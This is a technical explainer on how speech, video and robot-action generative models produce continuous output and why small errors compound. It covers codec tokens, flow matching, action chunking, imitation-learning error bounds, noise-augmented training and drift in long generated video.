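# Failure modes of generative models that output audio, video and robot actions

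## How audio, video and robot-action models produce their output

Generative models are AI systems that learn from many examples and then produce new material of the same kind. The best known produce text. Others produce speech, music, video or the commands that move a robot, and their failures often have no close counterpart in text. For example, a voice may change halfway through a sentence, or a gripper may close a centimetre short of a cup. Audio, video and robot-action models all produce continuous output, which consists of real-valued quantities, such as sound pressure, pixel brightness or joint position, that can be wrong by any small amount.

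That term needs a qualification straight away. Many speech models, and some robot models, never choose a real number. Internally they pick items from a fixed list, much as a text model does, and a separate component turns the picks into sound or motion. So "continuous" describes the signal that reaches a listener, a viewer or a motor, which is also the thing an evaluator has to measure. Only sometimes does it describe the model's own choices. (Strictly speaking, even the finished signal is digital, so computers round every value in it. The rounding is too fine to matter here.)

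Speech, video and robot models either adapt the loop that text models use to produce output or replace part of it. A text model picks each output from a fixed, finite list of items called tokens. For text, these are words and pieces of words, and the list often has tens of thousands of them. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token, the software draws one, and the drawn token is added to the input for the next step.

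### One spoken sentence

Two seconds of speech, recorded at a common rate of 24,000 samples per second, contains 48,000 measurements of air pressure. Predicting them one at a time is slow, so current systems first compress the sound, usually with a neural codec. A codec has an encoder that shrinks the signal, a quantizer that replaces the result with entries from a list, and a decoder that rebuilds the sound.

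*Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical codec, Mimi, built at the Paris lab Kyutai for a conversational model. Mimi's encoder turns each 80 milliseconds of sound (1,920 samples) into 512 numbers. The quantizer then replaces those numbers with eight choices, each from a "codebook" of 2,048 entries. Seven of the codebooks work in sequence. The first gives a rough match and each later one encodes what the previous ones left over, like giving a distance in kilometres, then metres, then centimetres. The eighth is separate and carries mostly linguistic content. Each choice is a codec token, a token that stands for a short stretch of sound or image and that a decoder turns back into a signal.

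At 12.5 frames per second and eight tokens per frame, one second of speech takes 100 codec tokens, compared with three or four tokens for the same speech as English text. The train sentence therefore needs 25 frames and 200 codec tokens, compared with perhaps seven text tokens. Five minutes of speech would take 30,000 steps if the model generated every token in a single sequence. Moshi avoids this by running a large network once per frame and using a small one to generate the eight tokens within the frame. Before the sound tokens, the model also generates a text token for the words it is about to speak, which Défossez and colleagues found improved the linguistic quality of its speech. The decoder then turns each finished frame into 80 milliseconds of audio.

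This recipe is still in wide use. *RubatoCodec* (2026) reports that the tokenizer of Qwen3-TTS, a recent text-to-speech system, also runs at 12.5 frames per second, and *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) calls generation with discrete tokens the mainstream approach in production. Developers favor it partly because they can reuse the training and serving tools they already have for text. Tokens are also mathematically convenient. *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025) explains that they convert a regression problem (predict a quantity) into a classification problem (pick from a list).

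A model that uses codebooks can only produce sounds that the codebooks can represent. dots.tts avoids codebooks and instead generates latents, the compressed numerical form in which a model generates sound or video before decoding. Its encoder reduces 48,000 samples per second to 25 latent frames per second, each with 128 real numbers. A language model advances 6.25 times per second of audio, and at each step a second network produces a block of four latent frames, which is 512 numbers and 160 milliseconds of sound.

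With no list of options, there is nothing to assign probabilities to in the usual way. The second network uses flow matching instead. Diffusion and flow matching are two related methods that generate an output by turning random noise into a signal in steps. *Wan* (2025), the technical report on an open video model, sets out the flow-matching version in a few lines. In training, take a real example x₁ and some random noise x₀, and mix them:

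x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, x₀, and at t = 1 it is the real example, x₁. The velocity, v = x₁ − x₀, points from the noise to the example. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the text prompt, and learns to predict v. Training penalizes the squared difference between the predicted and true velocities. To generate an output, the software draws fresh noise and moves it in several small steps, each in the direction the network predicts.

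Suppose the output is a single number, the noise is −0.4 and the right answer is 0.8. The velocity is 1.2, so four equal steps of 0.3 go from −0.4 through −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.8. A real network has many possible answers, so its path bends and the number of steps affects the result. The path also ends near a good answer but hardly ever exactly on one.

The effect of that small miss depends on the route. According to the dots.tts developers, a codec "snaps" an imperfect sample back to a valid sound before it reaches the listener. A continuous latent has no such buffer, so the decoder reproduces the error, which also feeds into the next step. The developers use this to explain why continuous speech models took longer to mature and to motivate their own design, but they don't measure the snapping itself. Snapping also ensures only that the decoder can play each token, not that the token is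 the right one.

### One video clip

A video frame at 1280 × 720 has 921,600 pixels with three colour values each, or about 2.8 million numbers. Wan's developers typically trained it on 81-frame clips at that resolution, which last about five seconds at sixteen frames per second. Each clip contains roughly 224 million numbers. No current network generates that many values directly with a reasonable amount of computation.

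Wan's encoder shrinks the clip fourfold in time and eightfold in height and width, and stores 16 numbers at each remaining position. The 81 frames become 21 time steps, one for the first frame and 20 for the other 80. The compressed clip contains about 4.8 million numbers, about 46 times fewer than the original pixel values. HunyuanVideo 1.5, according to *FrameForge* (2026), shrinks the picture sixteenfold in height and width but stores 32 numbers per position. The remaining steps resemble those for speech latents. The model starts with noise in the shape of the whole compressed clip, refines it using the text prompt, and passes it to a decoder that converts it to pixels. The model refines all 21 time steps together, so the end of the clip can influence its beginning, unlike in a text model that writes from left to right.

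This works for a short clip. For a long video, or one that has to respond to a user, developers have the model generate in chunks, which are short blocks of frames, sound or actions generated together. *ReelCache* (2026) describes the process as running on two timescales: the model removes noise step by step within each chunk, and the chunks follow one another in time. Each new chunk uses earlier ones as context, often only the most recent few, which the system keeps in a rolling memory. A long output in which every piece depends on the model's own earlier pieces is called a rollout. Speech models also produce rollouts, and robots in effect do too.

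Developers commonly train a model on clean histories, but during a rollout the model continues from its own imperfect output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. It can lead to drift, a gradual movement away from the starting quality, identity or task in which no single step is clearly wrong. *In-Distribution Forcing for Long Video Generation at Test Time* (2026) reports that in video, colours and textures shift and motion fades.

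Chunks also determine how quickly a video can respond. *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed the fastest earlier model of this type at 272 milliseconds per latent step, which decodes to four frames. Three passes through the main network took about 42 milliseconds each, and the decoder took 147. With a much lighter decoder and other savings, the paper's own model takes 36 milliseconds. People start to notice delays at around 50 to 60 milliseconds. The paper reasonably objects to quoting speed in frames per second, because a model that delivers thirty frames in one batch every second scores thirty frames per second, yet the user still waits a full second to see the effect of a key press.

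### One robot movement

The usual model for a robot task such as picking up a cup is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images, a written instruction and the current state of the joints, and outputs motor commands. An arm with six joints and a gripper needs seven numbers per command. At 50 commands per second, that is 350 numbers per second, far fewer than a video model produces.

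Robot-action models also work in chunks. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, distinguish the prediction horizon, the number of actions in a chunk, from the execution horizon, the number that the robot carries out before it switches to a new chunk. The execution horizon is often about half the prediction horizon. They give 50 commands per second as the target rate for π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. If a chunk at that rate holds 50 actions and the robot executes 25 of them before it replans, it updates its plan from a new observation every half second. If someone nudges a cup the robot is reaching for, the plan doesn't change until the next observation. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that the scene also keeps changing while the robot senses and computes, so a target can be out of date before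 the robot acts on it.

Shorter execution horizons make the robot more responsive, but they create more joins between chunks, and neighbouring chunks may conflict. In an example from Black and colleagues, the old chunk would take the robot above an obstacle and the new one would take it below, so switching halfway causes a violent jerk.

*ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches an action network to a vision-language model with 552 billion parameters. The action network turns noise into a chunk of commands in four flow-matching steps. In one set of simulated tasks, each chunk holds 16 commands, and the robot executes eight of them before replanning. In another set, a chunk takes 216 milliseconds to compute. A robot running at 50 commands per second would need ten commands in that time, so it would have to either pause or keep following the old chunk until the new one is ready.

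Some robot models use tokens instead. Yu and colleagues name RT-2, OpenVLA and FAST as examples. *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the simplest scheme, which sorts every number in a chunk into a bin, so 16 commands of seven numbers become 112 tokens. The tokenizer limits how fine a movement can be. If it divides a joint's 180-degree range into 256 bins, the model can't specify a movement finer than 0.7 degrees. FAST compresses the whole chunk before making tokens, so it needs fewer. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes a third option, called OFT, which predicts all the numbers in the chunk directly in one pass, without tokens or noise.

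### Where the comparison with text breaks down

Errors in a robot's joint angles vary in size, whereas a text model either picks the expected token or picks another, which may be just as good. A joint angle can be off by a degree or a thousandth of a degree, and it will almost always be off by some amount, so exact agreement is not a usable standard. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the strong guarantees for models that imitate an expert depend on low error on exact-match measures, which a learner can achieve for discrete choices but not for continuous ones. The paper connects this to errors that compound over a task. In practice, an evaluator has to choose a tolerance to suit the task. A one-millimetre error is negligible when a robot wipes a table but may be too large when it plugs in a charger.

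Continuous output also has no complete written form. A text model's output is a string of characters, which can be written down in full. A transcript of speech keeps the words but loses the rest, including much of the prosody, which is the pitch, rhythm, loudness and pausing of speech. Pitch is how high or low a voice sounds. Its measurable counterpart is the fundamental frequency, the number of times per second that the vocal folds open and close. "You're leaving" is a statement when the pitch falls at the end and a question when it rises. Punctuation can show that difference, but it conveys little of a tired or sarcastic tone.

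Those last two are paralinguistic cues, which convey information such as emotion, age or sarcasm through how something is said. *Which Evaluation for Which Model?* (de Seyssel and Dhekane, 2025) uses "paralinguistic" more narrowly, for passing expression, and calls lasting traits such as accent and speaker identity "indexical". It separates both from linguistic content and signal fidelity. These distinctions are useful in diagnosis because a recording can have clear audio, the right voice and the right words but still deliver bad news in a cheerful tone.

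Video has no standard transcript, and a caption records only what its author noticed. A robot's log can record every command exactly, but it leaves out what happened to the objects the robot handled, such as a cup. Gao and colleagues point out that whether a robot has completed its task depends on physical effects, so a plausible sequence of actions isn't enough to show that it has.

The remaining difference is how much time there is to check the output. Another program can check a chatbot's answer before the user sees it, which only adds a delay. A live voice or a moving arm can't wait for such a check. Black and colleagues point out that a slow language model annoys its user, while a slow robot may spill coffee in someone's lap. This limit applies only to live systems. A studio can inspect a generated voice-over or film clip for as long as it likes before release.

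### Three designs for voice systems

Time pressure has changed system design most in conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) distinguishes three designs, with the company's own products as examples.

In a cascaded system, one model transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply, and a third model reads it aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. Only text passes between the stages, so the language model never receives the user's tone of voice. The delays from each stage also add up. Défossez and colleagues put the typical total at several seconds, whereas people in conversation respond after 230 milliseconds on average. However, a cascade writes its reply before producing any sound, so a text-based check can be run on the reply first.

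In a turn-based system, such as OpenAI's later Advanced Voice Mode, one model takes in audio and produces audio, so it can preserve tone. But the model still waits for the user to finish speaking, which a small program called a turn detector judges from silence. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that the system cuts the user off if the detector guesses too early and seems sluggish if it guesses too late.

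Full-duplex systems can listen and speak at the same time. Défossez and colleagues presented Moshi in 2024 as the first such spoken language model to run in real time. It processes the user's audio and its own as two parallel streams, so the two don't have to take turns. This matters because overlapping speech makes up 10 to 20 percent of speaking time. Moshi's delay in practice was about 200 milliseconds. OpenAI brought the design to ChatGPT in July 2026 with GPT-Live, which can speak, pause, interrupt or keep listening many times per second. It sends harder questions to a separate model in the background.

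Full-duplex systems do not divide a conversation into separate messages. Uberti and Malkani explain that much of the software around GPT-Live, including parts of its safety infrastructure, is still built for separate messages, so a server infers them from partial transcripts and timing. The text, the timing and even the speaker of the newest message can change as more speech arrives, after the user has already heard the audio.

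### Poor quality and unsafe behaviour

Some failures only make the output worse, such as a metallic voice, a flickering background, or a robot that needs two tries to grasp a cup. Others matter for safety because they can injure or deceive someone or bypass a limit that the developers set. The two kinds call for different responses, but their causes overlap.

The same fault can be both a quality defect and a safety problem. A jerk between chunks of motion looks ugly in an animated character, but it may cause a robot arm to hit a person beside it. If a speech model slides out of its assigned voice into another, the listener hears a glitch, and if the new voice belongs to a real person, the model is impersonating them. OpenAI restricts GPT-Live to preset voices, with safeguards against imitating real people. Yu and colleagues' robot trials may be another example. Their policy with the smallest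 backbone failed to insert a charger in six of ten ordinary attempts, and when they moved the objects around, it also triggered several safety stops because the arms had too little clearance. Poor spatial precision could explain both the failed insertions and the safety stops, though they did not trace the cause.

Unsafe output can also score well on every measure of quality. For example, a flawless copy of a stranger's voice has no audible defects that would lower its score.

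## Why small errors can grow faster in continuous outputs

When a model continues from its own output, one mistake can lead to more. How fast they build up depends on both the model and the system it controls. Most of the theory comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, trains the model's policy, which is its rule for choosing each action, to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, point out that training a text model to predict the next token is also behaviour cloning, so the theory applies to both text and robots. The theory describes how the damage from mistakes grows with the number of steps in a task, called its horizon.

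### When the choices are discrete

Suppose a policy trained on recordings of an expert picks actions from a list. In situations the expert encountered, it picks a different action from the expert with probability ε. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the policy would make Tε mistakes on average in a task of T steps. But a mistake can lead to a situation that the recordings don't cover, where the policy may keep making mistakes until the task ends.

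Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that if the penalty at each step is at most one, the policy's total expected penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Roughly, the policy can first go wrong at any of T steps, each with probability ε, and going wrong can spoil at most T steps. For T = 50 and ε = 0.001, the extra penalty would be 0.05 if mistakes didn't affect later steps, whereas the bound allows 2.5. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do show this quadratic growth, and they cite a sequence-prediction example whose formula gives about 1.2 expected mistakes for the same numbers.

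DAgger, a remedy for compounding errors, runs the learned policy, asks an expert for the right action in every situation the policy reaches, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the extra error grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T. However, an expert must be available during training.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that ordinary behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for text models, can do better than the old bound suggests, even without an expert to query. If the policy assigns probability p to the expert's action, the penalty is −log p, which is 0.69 for p = 0.5 and 4.6 for p = 0.01. The probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so adding up the log penalties scores the whole sequence. A low total means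 that the policy's entire runs resemble the expert's.

Under certain conditions, the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given performance does not depend on the horizon, the number of steps in the task. The family of possible policies must include the expert's and must not be too complex, which in practice means using the same parameters at every step. The total reward must also stay within a fixed range, however long the task is. If reward instead accumulates at every step, the loss relative to a deterministic expert, one that always acts the same way in the same situation, grows linearly with the horizon. Foster and colleagues tested the predicted independence from the horizon on an Atari game and a simulated walking robot, and found that performance did not get worse with longer horizons in either. Their simplified text-generation experiments mostly agreed, though they call those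 results "more nuanced".

### Exact agreement is out of reach

These guarantees are useful only if ε is small. Simchowitz and colleagues use an example to show why a learner can't achieve that with continuous actions. A learner has to estimate an unknown curve over the interval from 0 to 1 from n noise-free samples. The curve's slope never exceeds one, so the learner can get the typical error down to about 1/n. But the curve could take many slightly different values between the samples, so the learner will almost never match it exactly. If any miss counts as a full mistake, the error rate ε stays at 100 percent however many samples there are. With ε = 1 and T = 50, the T²ε bound guarantees only that the extra cost is at most 2,500, which is useless for a task that can't cost more than 50.

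Switching to the logarithmic loss doesn't help if the expert is deterministic. The analysis by Foster and colleagues requires the learner's policy to be close to the expert's in Hellinger distance, which measures how much two probability distributions overlap. If the expert always outputs 0.8 and the learner always outputs 0.8001, the distributions don't overlap at all, so the distance is at its maximum, just as it would be if the learner always output −5. The problem is specific to deterministic experts, because an expert whose actions vary randomly leaves some overlap.

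A learner can make the squared distance between its action and the expert's small, but the effect of the remaining deviation depends on how the system responds to it.

### A worked example

Let e(t) be the deviation from the expert's path at step t, starting from zero. Suppose each step adds a fresh error of 0.01 and multiplies the existing deviation by a fixed number a:

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + 0.01

| a | After 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps |
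|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 11.6 |

At a = 0.9, old errors fade about as fast as new ones arrive, so the total levels off near 0.1. At a = 1.0, the errors add up. At a = 1.1, the total passes 11, over a thousand times the error added at each step. But after ten steps the totals are still fairly close, so a short test could easily miss the difference.

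More accurate predictions extend the usable horizon much less when a exceeds one. Halving the fresh error to 0.005 doubles the horizon if a = 1.0, but adds only about seven steps if a = 1.1.

The value of a, the factor by which a deviation is multiplied at each step, depends on the learned policy as well as the physical system. Left alone, a robot arm might return towards its resting position, keeping 0.9 of any deviation from one step to the next. An expert who corrects by −0.4 times the deviation lowers a to 0.5. A learned policy that wrongly pushes the same arm by +0.2 times the deviation raises a to 1.1, so the deviation grows. If the expert never strayed in that direction while being recorded, the demonstrations don't show the right correction, and a policy can match all of them and still push the wrong way.

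### Exponential growth in a stable system

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that small errors can grow faster in continuous outputs even when the system looks harmless. In their setting, the state and the action are lists of real numbers, and together they fully determine the next state by a rule the learner doesn't know. The learner receives n recordings of a deterministic expert and has no further contact with the expert or the system.

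They also require exponential stability, which means that the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially. Formally, take two runs of the system with slightly different starting states and commands. There must be constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that:

gap after t steps ≤ C·ρᵗ·(starting gap) + the sum over steps k = 1, …, t of C·ρᵗ⁻ᵏ·(difference in commands at step k)

With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, for example, an initial one-centimetre gap shrinks to at most 0.35 centimetres after ten steps of identical commands. The requirement applies both to the system on its own and to the system under the expert's control.

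Even so, in some families of such problems, every learner that returns a "simple" policy does badly on at least one problem. A simple policy is smooth and reacts only to the current state, and any random noise in it is the same in every state. On that problem, the error in actual runs is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ·εₙ, up to a ceiling, where H is the horizon and εₙ is the error that a good learner can reach on the expert's own data with n demonstrations. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 11 for 50 steps, 130 for 100 and 17,000 for 200. If εₙ falls in proportion to 1/n, doubling the number of demonstrations lengthens the horizon by only about 14 steps for the same error bound. The bound holds however the learner uses the demonstrations, so it also applies to reinforcement learning on the same fixed data.

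Related theorems show that smooth policies whose randomness varies with the state can still compound errors, but large errors become rare and the proven minimum damage is smaller. If the system is unstable without the expert's corrections, errors can grow by a factor as large as 2ᴴ, and no policy can avoid exponential growth without better data.

### Two systems that the learner cannot tell apart

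The proof builds two systems, A and B, each with two coordinates and its own expert. Near the resting point, the recordings vary only in the second coordinate, where the two systems and their experts behave identically. The systems and their experts differ in the first coordinate.

Because the learned policy is smooth, its response to a small error in the first coordinate near the resting point is roughly a fixed multiple, g, of that error. With the theorem's constants, each step multiplies the error by 1.25 + g in system A and by −0.94 + g in system B, where a negative multiplier means that the error switches sides. Errors shrink only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires g to be between −2.25 and −0.25 in system A and between −0.06 and 1.94 in system B. No single value works for both. The best compromise is about −0.16, which makes errors grow by about 9 percent per step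 in either system.

Both systems are stable without control input, so a policy that always output zero would be safe. In system A, however, that stability depends on a link between the two coordinates. The recordings show how the expert responds to the second coordinate, and copying that response cancels the link. A learner can avoid copying it, but then it fails to imitate the expert.

The error in the first coordinate originates in a separate region, where half of the recordings begin. There, the expert applies a complicated function that brings the system to rest in one move. The learner can only approximate this function, so it misses the resting point slightly along the first coordinate, the direction about which it has no information.

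### The simulation

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a four-dimensional version of this construction, slightly less unstable than the one in the proof. They trained small neural networks on 8,192 demonstrations and measured how far each policy strayed in a direction the expert never moves. They ran the policies from 80 starting points for up to 32 steps.

With plain behaviour cloning, the deviation grew steadily over the run. During training, the error on held-out expert data fell while the error in actual runs rose. A developer who tracked only the held-out error would have kept training a policy that was getting worse.

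A diffusion policy strayed less than behaviour cloning. Executing its actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further, and the researchers saw no exponential growth in error with chunking. But random commands beat all the learned policies over the longer runs. Their errors were larger at first but did not accumulate, because the system settles by itself. The researchers designed this system to be difficult, so the ranking may not hold for an ordinary robot. The experiment does confirm that the errors grow because of the policy's feedback and not because of the system.

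### Policies that escape the bound

A policy can fall outside the main theorem by lacking any one of the features that define a simple policy. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a system whose state is a single number. Each step multiplies the error by either +ρ or −ρ before the learner's command takes effect, where ρ is now greater than one and the learner doesn't know the sign. If ρ = 1.1, for example, no command that is a fixed multiple of the error works for both signs.

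A policy can succeed by alternating between two corrections, one that cancels the error if the sign is plus and one that cancels it if the sign is minus. One of the two must be right, so the error reaches exactly zero within two steps, although a wrong first correction temporarily makes it 2.2 times as large. A policy with memory can instead infer the sign from the effect of its last command and cancel the error from then on. Choosing between the two corrections at random also works most of the time, as does a rule that switches abruptly between them depending on the size of the error. These are toy strategies, but they help to explain why diffusion policies and chunking might have an advantage even when the expert has only one way of doing the task. The usual explanation for diffusion policies is that they can represent several ways of doing a task.

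Better data can also limit how fast errors grow. If the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, the error of plain behaviour cloning grows at most linearly with the horizon, even for systems that are unstable on their own, provided that the expert keeps them stable. But skilled experts' demonstrations tend to stay close to that path, because experts seldom make the mistakes a learner would need to recover from.

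### Why chunks and noisy demonstrations help

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved practical guarantees for both ideas. They showed that, for systems that are stable on their own, executing long enough chunks of actions keeps the error in actual runs within a constant factor of the error on expert data, however long the run. One condition is that the learned policy must be stable in the system it implicitly models, even if that model is wrong.

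The robot doesn't check the state while it executes a chunk of actions, so the policy can't amplify a deviation during that time and the system's own stability reduces it. Suppose the deviation is multiplied by 0.9 at each step but doubles whenever the policy replans. If the policy replans at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.8 per step. With chunks of seven steps, each chunk multiplies the deviation by 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96, so it shrinks. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's stability constants, so fairly short chunks are often enough.

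The guarantee holds only if the robot executes the chunk, so it doesn't cover a policy that predicts eight actions, carries out one and then replans. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a difficult simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. The robot succeeded much more often when it executed slightly longer chunks, while the number of actions it predicted mattered much less. The policy could observe the full state, so the benefit can't have come from making up for hidden information.

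The tool-hanging policy commands positions for the gripper, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them, which makes the system the policy commands stable. Chunking performed very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that lacks this stability. Long chunks also make a robot less responsive, which is a good reason to make them no longer than stability requires.

For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations instead. In some of them, they add random noise to the expert's commands before the system carries them out, but record the original commands in the dataset. The recordings then show how the expert recovers from small disturbances. The noise also pushes the system furthest in the directions in which errors grow fastest, so the learner gets the most data on correcting those errors. With half the demonstrations noisy and half clean, the error bound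 grows linearly with the horizon.

On simulated running and walking robots, the method performed about as well as DAgger, without running the learned policy during data collection. Recording the noisy commands instead of the intended ones gave catastrophic results. But the theory assumes smooth dynamics, which is a strong assumption when a gripper touches a hard object. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that random noise may be undesirable on highly dexterous robots.

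### Whether this applies to sound and video

The exponential theorem is a worst-case result about control systems, so it shows that some stable systems have this problem but not that most robots do. By contrast, the walking-robot test by Foster and colleagues used continuous actions and found no effect of the horizon.

The theorem applies to speech and video only by analogy, and in some respects the analogy is poor. The proof depends on the system's dynamics being unknown to the learner. If they were known, the learner could be restricted to policies that keep the system stable. When a video model generates a frame, its next state is just the history plus the new frame, so no unknown physics comes between the output and the next input. The theorem also assumes that the expert has one correct action in each state, whereas a sentence or a scene can continue in many acceptable ways. Models that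 generate by diffusion or flow matching also generally fall outside the class of simple policies.

The recursion applies better to continuous outputs. For a speech or video model, the factor a measures how strongly an error in the history affects the next piece of output. It is below one if the model tends to correct a slightly distorted voice, and above one if the model treats the distortion as part of the voice and exaggerates it. No theorem gives the value of a in advance, so researchers have to measure it for each model.

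*Macro-from-Micro Planning for High-Quality and Parallelized Autoregressive Long Video Generation* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explicitly applies imitation theory to video. It treats the frames so far as the state and the next frame as the action, and concludes that the total error lies between Tε and T²ε, which is the older polynomial bound rather than the exponential one. This is a reasonable argument for having fewer steps in sequence, which the paper's method achieves by planning keyframes first. But the derivation doesn't measure how fast errors grow in video, and it doesn't settle what should count as an error when almost every pixel is slightly off.

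### Whether rounding to a fixed list helps

Rounding continuous values to a fixed list removes small errors but can enlarge bigger ones. In the recursion, a deviation too small to change the model's choice of token resets to zero, and the next step starts from a clean history. This is consistent with the dots.tts paper's argument about codecs "snapping" imperfect samples. A larger deviation changes the token, and the error jumps to the distance between two entries on the list.

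In a simple setting, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares models that predict a moving object's next position as coordinates with models that choose it from a finite list. The coordinate models accumulated errors faster, partly because nothing keeps their outputs within bounds. The paper describes the finite list as a form of "error correction".

For robots, the benefit of rounding is less clear. A speech model that uses codec tokens conditions on those same tokens, so rounding cleans up its input. A robot model rounds its commands, but this doesn't correct errors in the positions of the arm and the cup. Rounding also adds error. If the bins are 0.7 degrees wide, a joint command can be off by up to 0.35 degrees at every step. This error replaces the 0.01 in the recursion, and a is no lower than before.

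Simchowitz and colleagues warn that this rounding error can compound exponentially. Cao and Xie proved that it grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the policy is smooth in a probabilistic sense, meaning that nearby states lead to almost the same distribution of actions. Ordinary smoothness, in which a small change of state causes a proportionally small change of action, still allows exponential growth. More demonstrations reduce the learning error but not the rounding error. Learned tokenizers can violate the probabilistic smoothness condition even when their average error on the expert's data is small, while simple bins are less prone to this.

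Using tokens also does not guarantee that a generator will correct a visible fault. VAR is an image model that predicts tokens from a coarse version of the picture to a fine one. *Adversarial Error Correction for Visual Autoregressive Generation* (2026) inserted patches of noise at the fourth level of detail. VAR treated the noise as part of the picture instead of removing it, and the distortion spread through levels five to nine. This error grew across levels of detail, not over time.

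### Training with noise

Developers who want to keep continuous latents can instead add noise to the histories the model trains on, so that it learns to discount errors in its own output. In the trajectory experiments in *From Kepler to Newton*, the model saw 50 points and generated the next 50. A moderate amount of noise gave the most accurate results. Errors still accumulated when there was too little noise, and the model had trouble learning the trajectory when there was too much.

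Engineers use the same remedy for simulated fluids. *Predicting Sparse Observables in Parameterized Unsteady Flows Using Coarse-Mesh Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a model that generates long rollouts of a changing flow. At every step of its training rollouts, the software adds noise of random strength, up to a quarter of each variable's normal variation, so the model trains on histories that range from nearly clean to badly corrupted.

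Pasini, Nistal and colleagues (2024) tested the approach on music in *Continuous Autoregressive Models with Noise Augmentation Avoid Error Accumulation*. Their model, CAM, generates about 12 latents per second, each with 64 numbers, and was trained on about 20,000 recordings of single instruments. In training, each latent x in the history becomes k·(noise) + (1 − k)·x, with k drawn at random between 0 and 1. The main network is not given k, so it has to estimate how reliable each part of the history is. During generation, CAM also adds a little noise (level 0.02) to each new latent before feeding it back.

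The researchers compared the first ten seconds of output with the next ten using Fréchet audio distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated audio are from those of real recordings, so lower scores are better.

| Model | First 10 seconds | Next 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| CAM, trained with noise | 0.405 | 0.394 |
| MAR, trained without noise | 0.442 | 0.453 |
| GIVT, trained with noise | 0.514 | 0.511 |
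| GIVT, trained without noise | 0.865 | 0.931 |

MAR and GIVT are earlier designs that also generate continuous latents, and Pasini and colleagues rebuilt them at a similar size. When trained without noise, both got worse in the second ten seconds. With noise, CAM and GIVT got slightly better, perhaps because the model has a full ten seconds of context by then. These changes between the two halves are small and the paper gives no margin of error for them, so the clearest gain is in GIVT's overall quality. The comparison includes no model that uses codec tokens, so it can't show whether noise-trained latents are more stable than tokens.

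The second ten seconds add about 128 latents to the rollout. If an error grew by 5 percent per step, as in the control theorem, it would become roughly 500 times larger over those steps. The scores of the models trained without noise worsened by between 2 and 8 percent. The comparison is rough because Fréchet audio distance doesn't measure deviation from a single correct output, but these music models were nowhere near the exponential worst case.

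## Gradual drift in long generated video

Exposure bias is easier to see in video than in music. When a model that makes a convincing five-second clip continues from its own frames, the scene can turn into glowing, textureless shapes within fifteen seconds. Researchers have studied this mostly in models derived from the small, open 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1.

### One rollout, chunk by chunk

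Po, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *BAgger*, adapted that model to generate video in chunks of three latent frames. They trained it on Wan's usual five-second clips of 81 frames, or 21 latent frames. A training clip therefore has seven chunks, while a 50-second video has about 67.

The model generates the first chunk of a rollout from noise and the prompt, with a slight error such as a little too much contrast. Contrast seldom changes suddenly in real footage, so the model has learned to carry it over from one chunk to the next. The second chunk keeps the extra contrast and may add more. The model's context holds only about five seconds of video, so after about seven chunks the first one drops out, and the model has to continue from later chunks that contain more error.

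In *Clean Forcing*, Wang, Shin and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a drifted history by running the network twice on the same partly denoised chunk, once with a drifted history and once with a clean one. Any difference in the predicted velocity, the direction in which the network moves the noisy latents, had to come from the history. When they repeated this with fresh random noise, about 95 percent of the difference stayed the same, which shows that a drifted history pushes the model in a consistent direction rather than just making it less certain.

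The push also persists over time. *LongForcing* (2026), from Alibaba's AMAP unit and Tsinghua University, tracked the average value of each latent channel in 20 long videos. The values moved steadily away from where they started, and many channels moved in the same direction in all the videos. Errors in a consistent direction build up faster than random errors, which partly cancel. Sixty-seven errors of equal size typically add up to about eight times one of them if their directions are random, but to 67 times if they all have the same direction.

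According to Po and colleagues, drift causes over-saturated colour, over-smoothed detail and less varied motion. Objects can also lose their identity. *Error Analyses of Auto-Regressive Video Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a stop sign that jitters, deforms and disappears, a loaf of bread that breaks into several loaves, and a monkey whose fur changes colour.

Interactive world models, which generate a scene in response to key presses or camera commands, can also stop responding to them correctly. Ouyang, Teng and colleagues (2026) explain in *DCARL* that the model gets worse at interpreting camera commands as the frames look less like real video. It learned how a command such as "turn left" changes the view of a recognizable street. In some rollouts in *LongForcing*, the geometry collapsed into horizontal bands, leaving little structure for a turn to change.

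### Forgetting without getting worse

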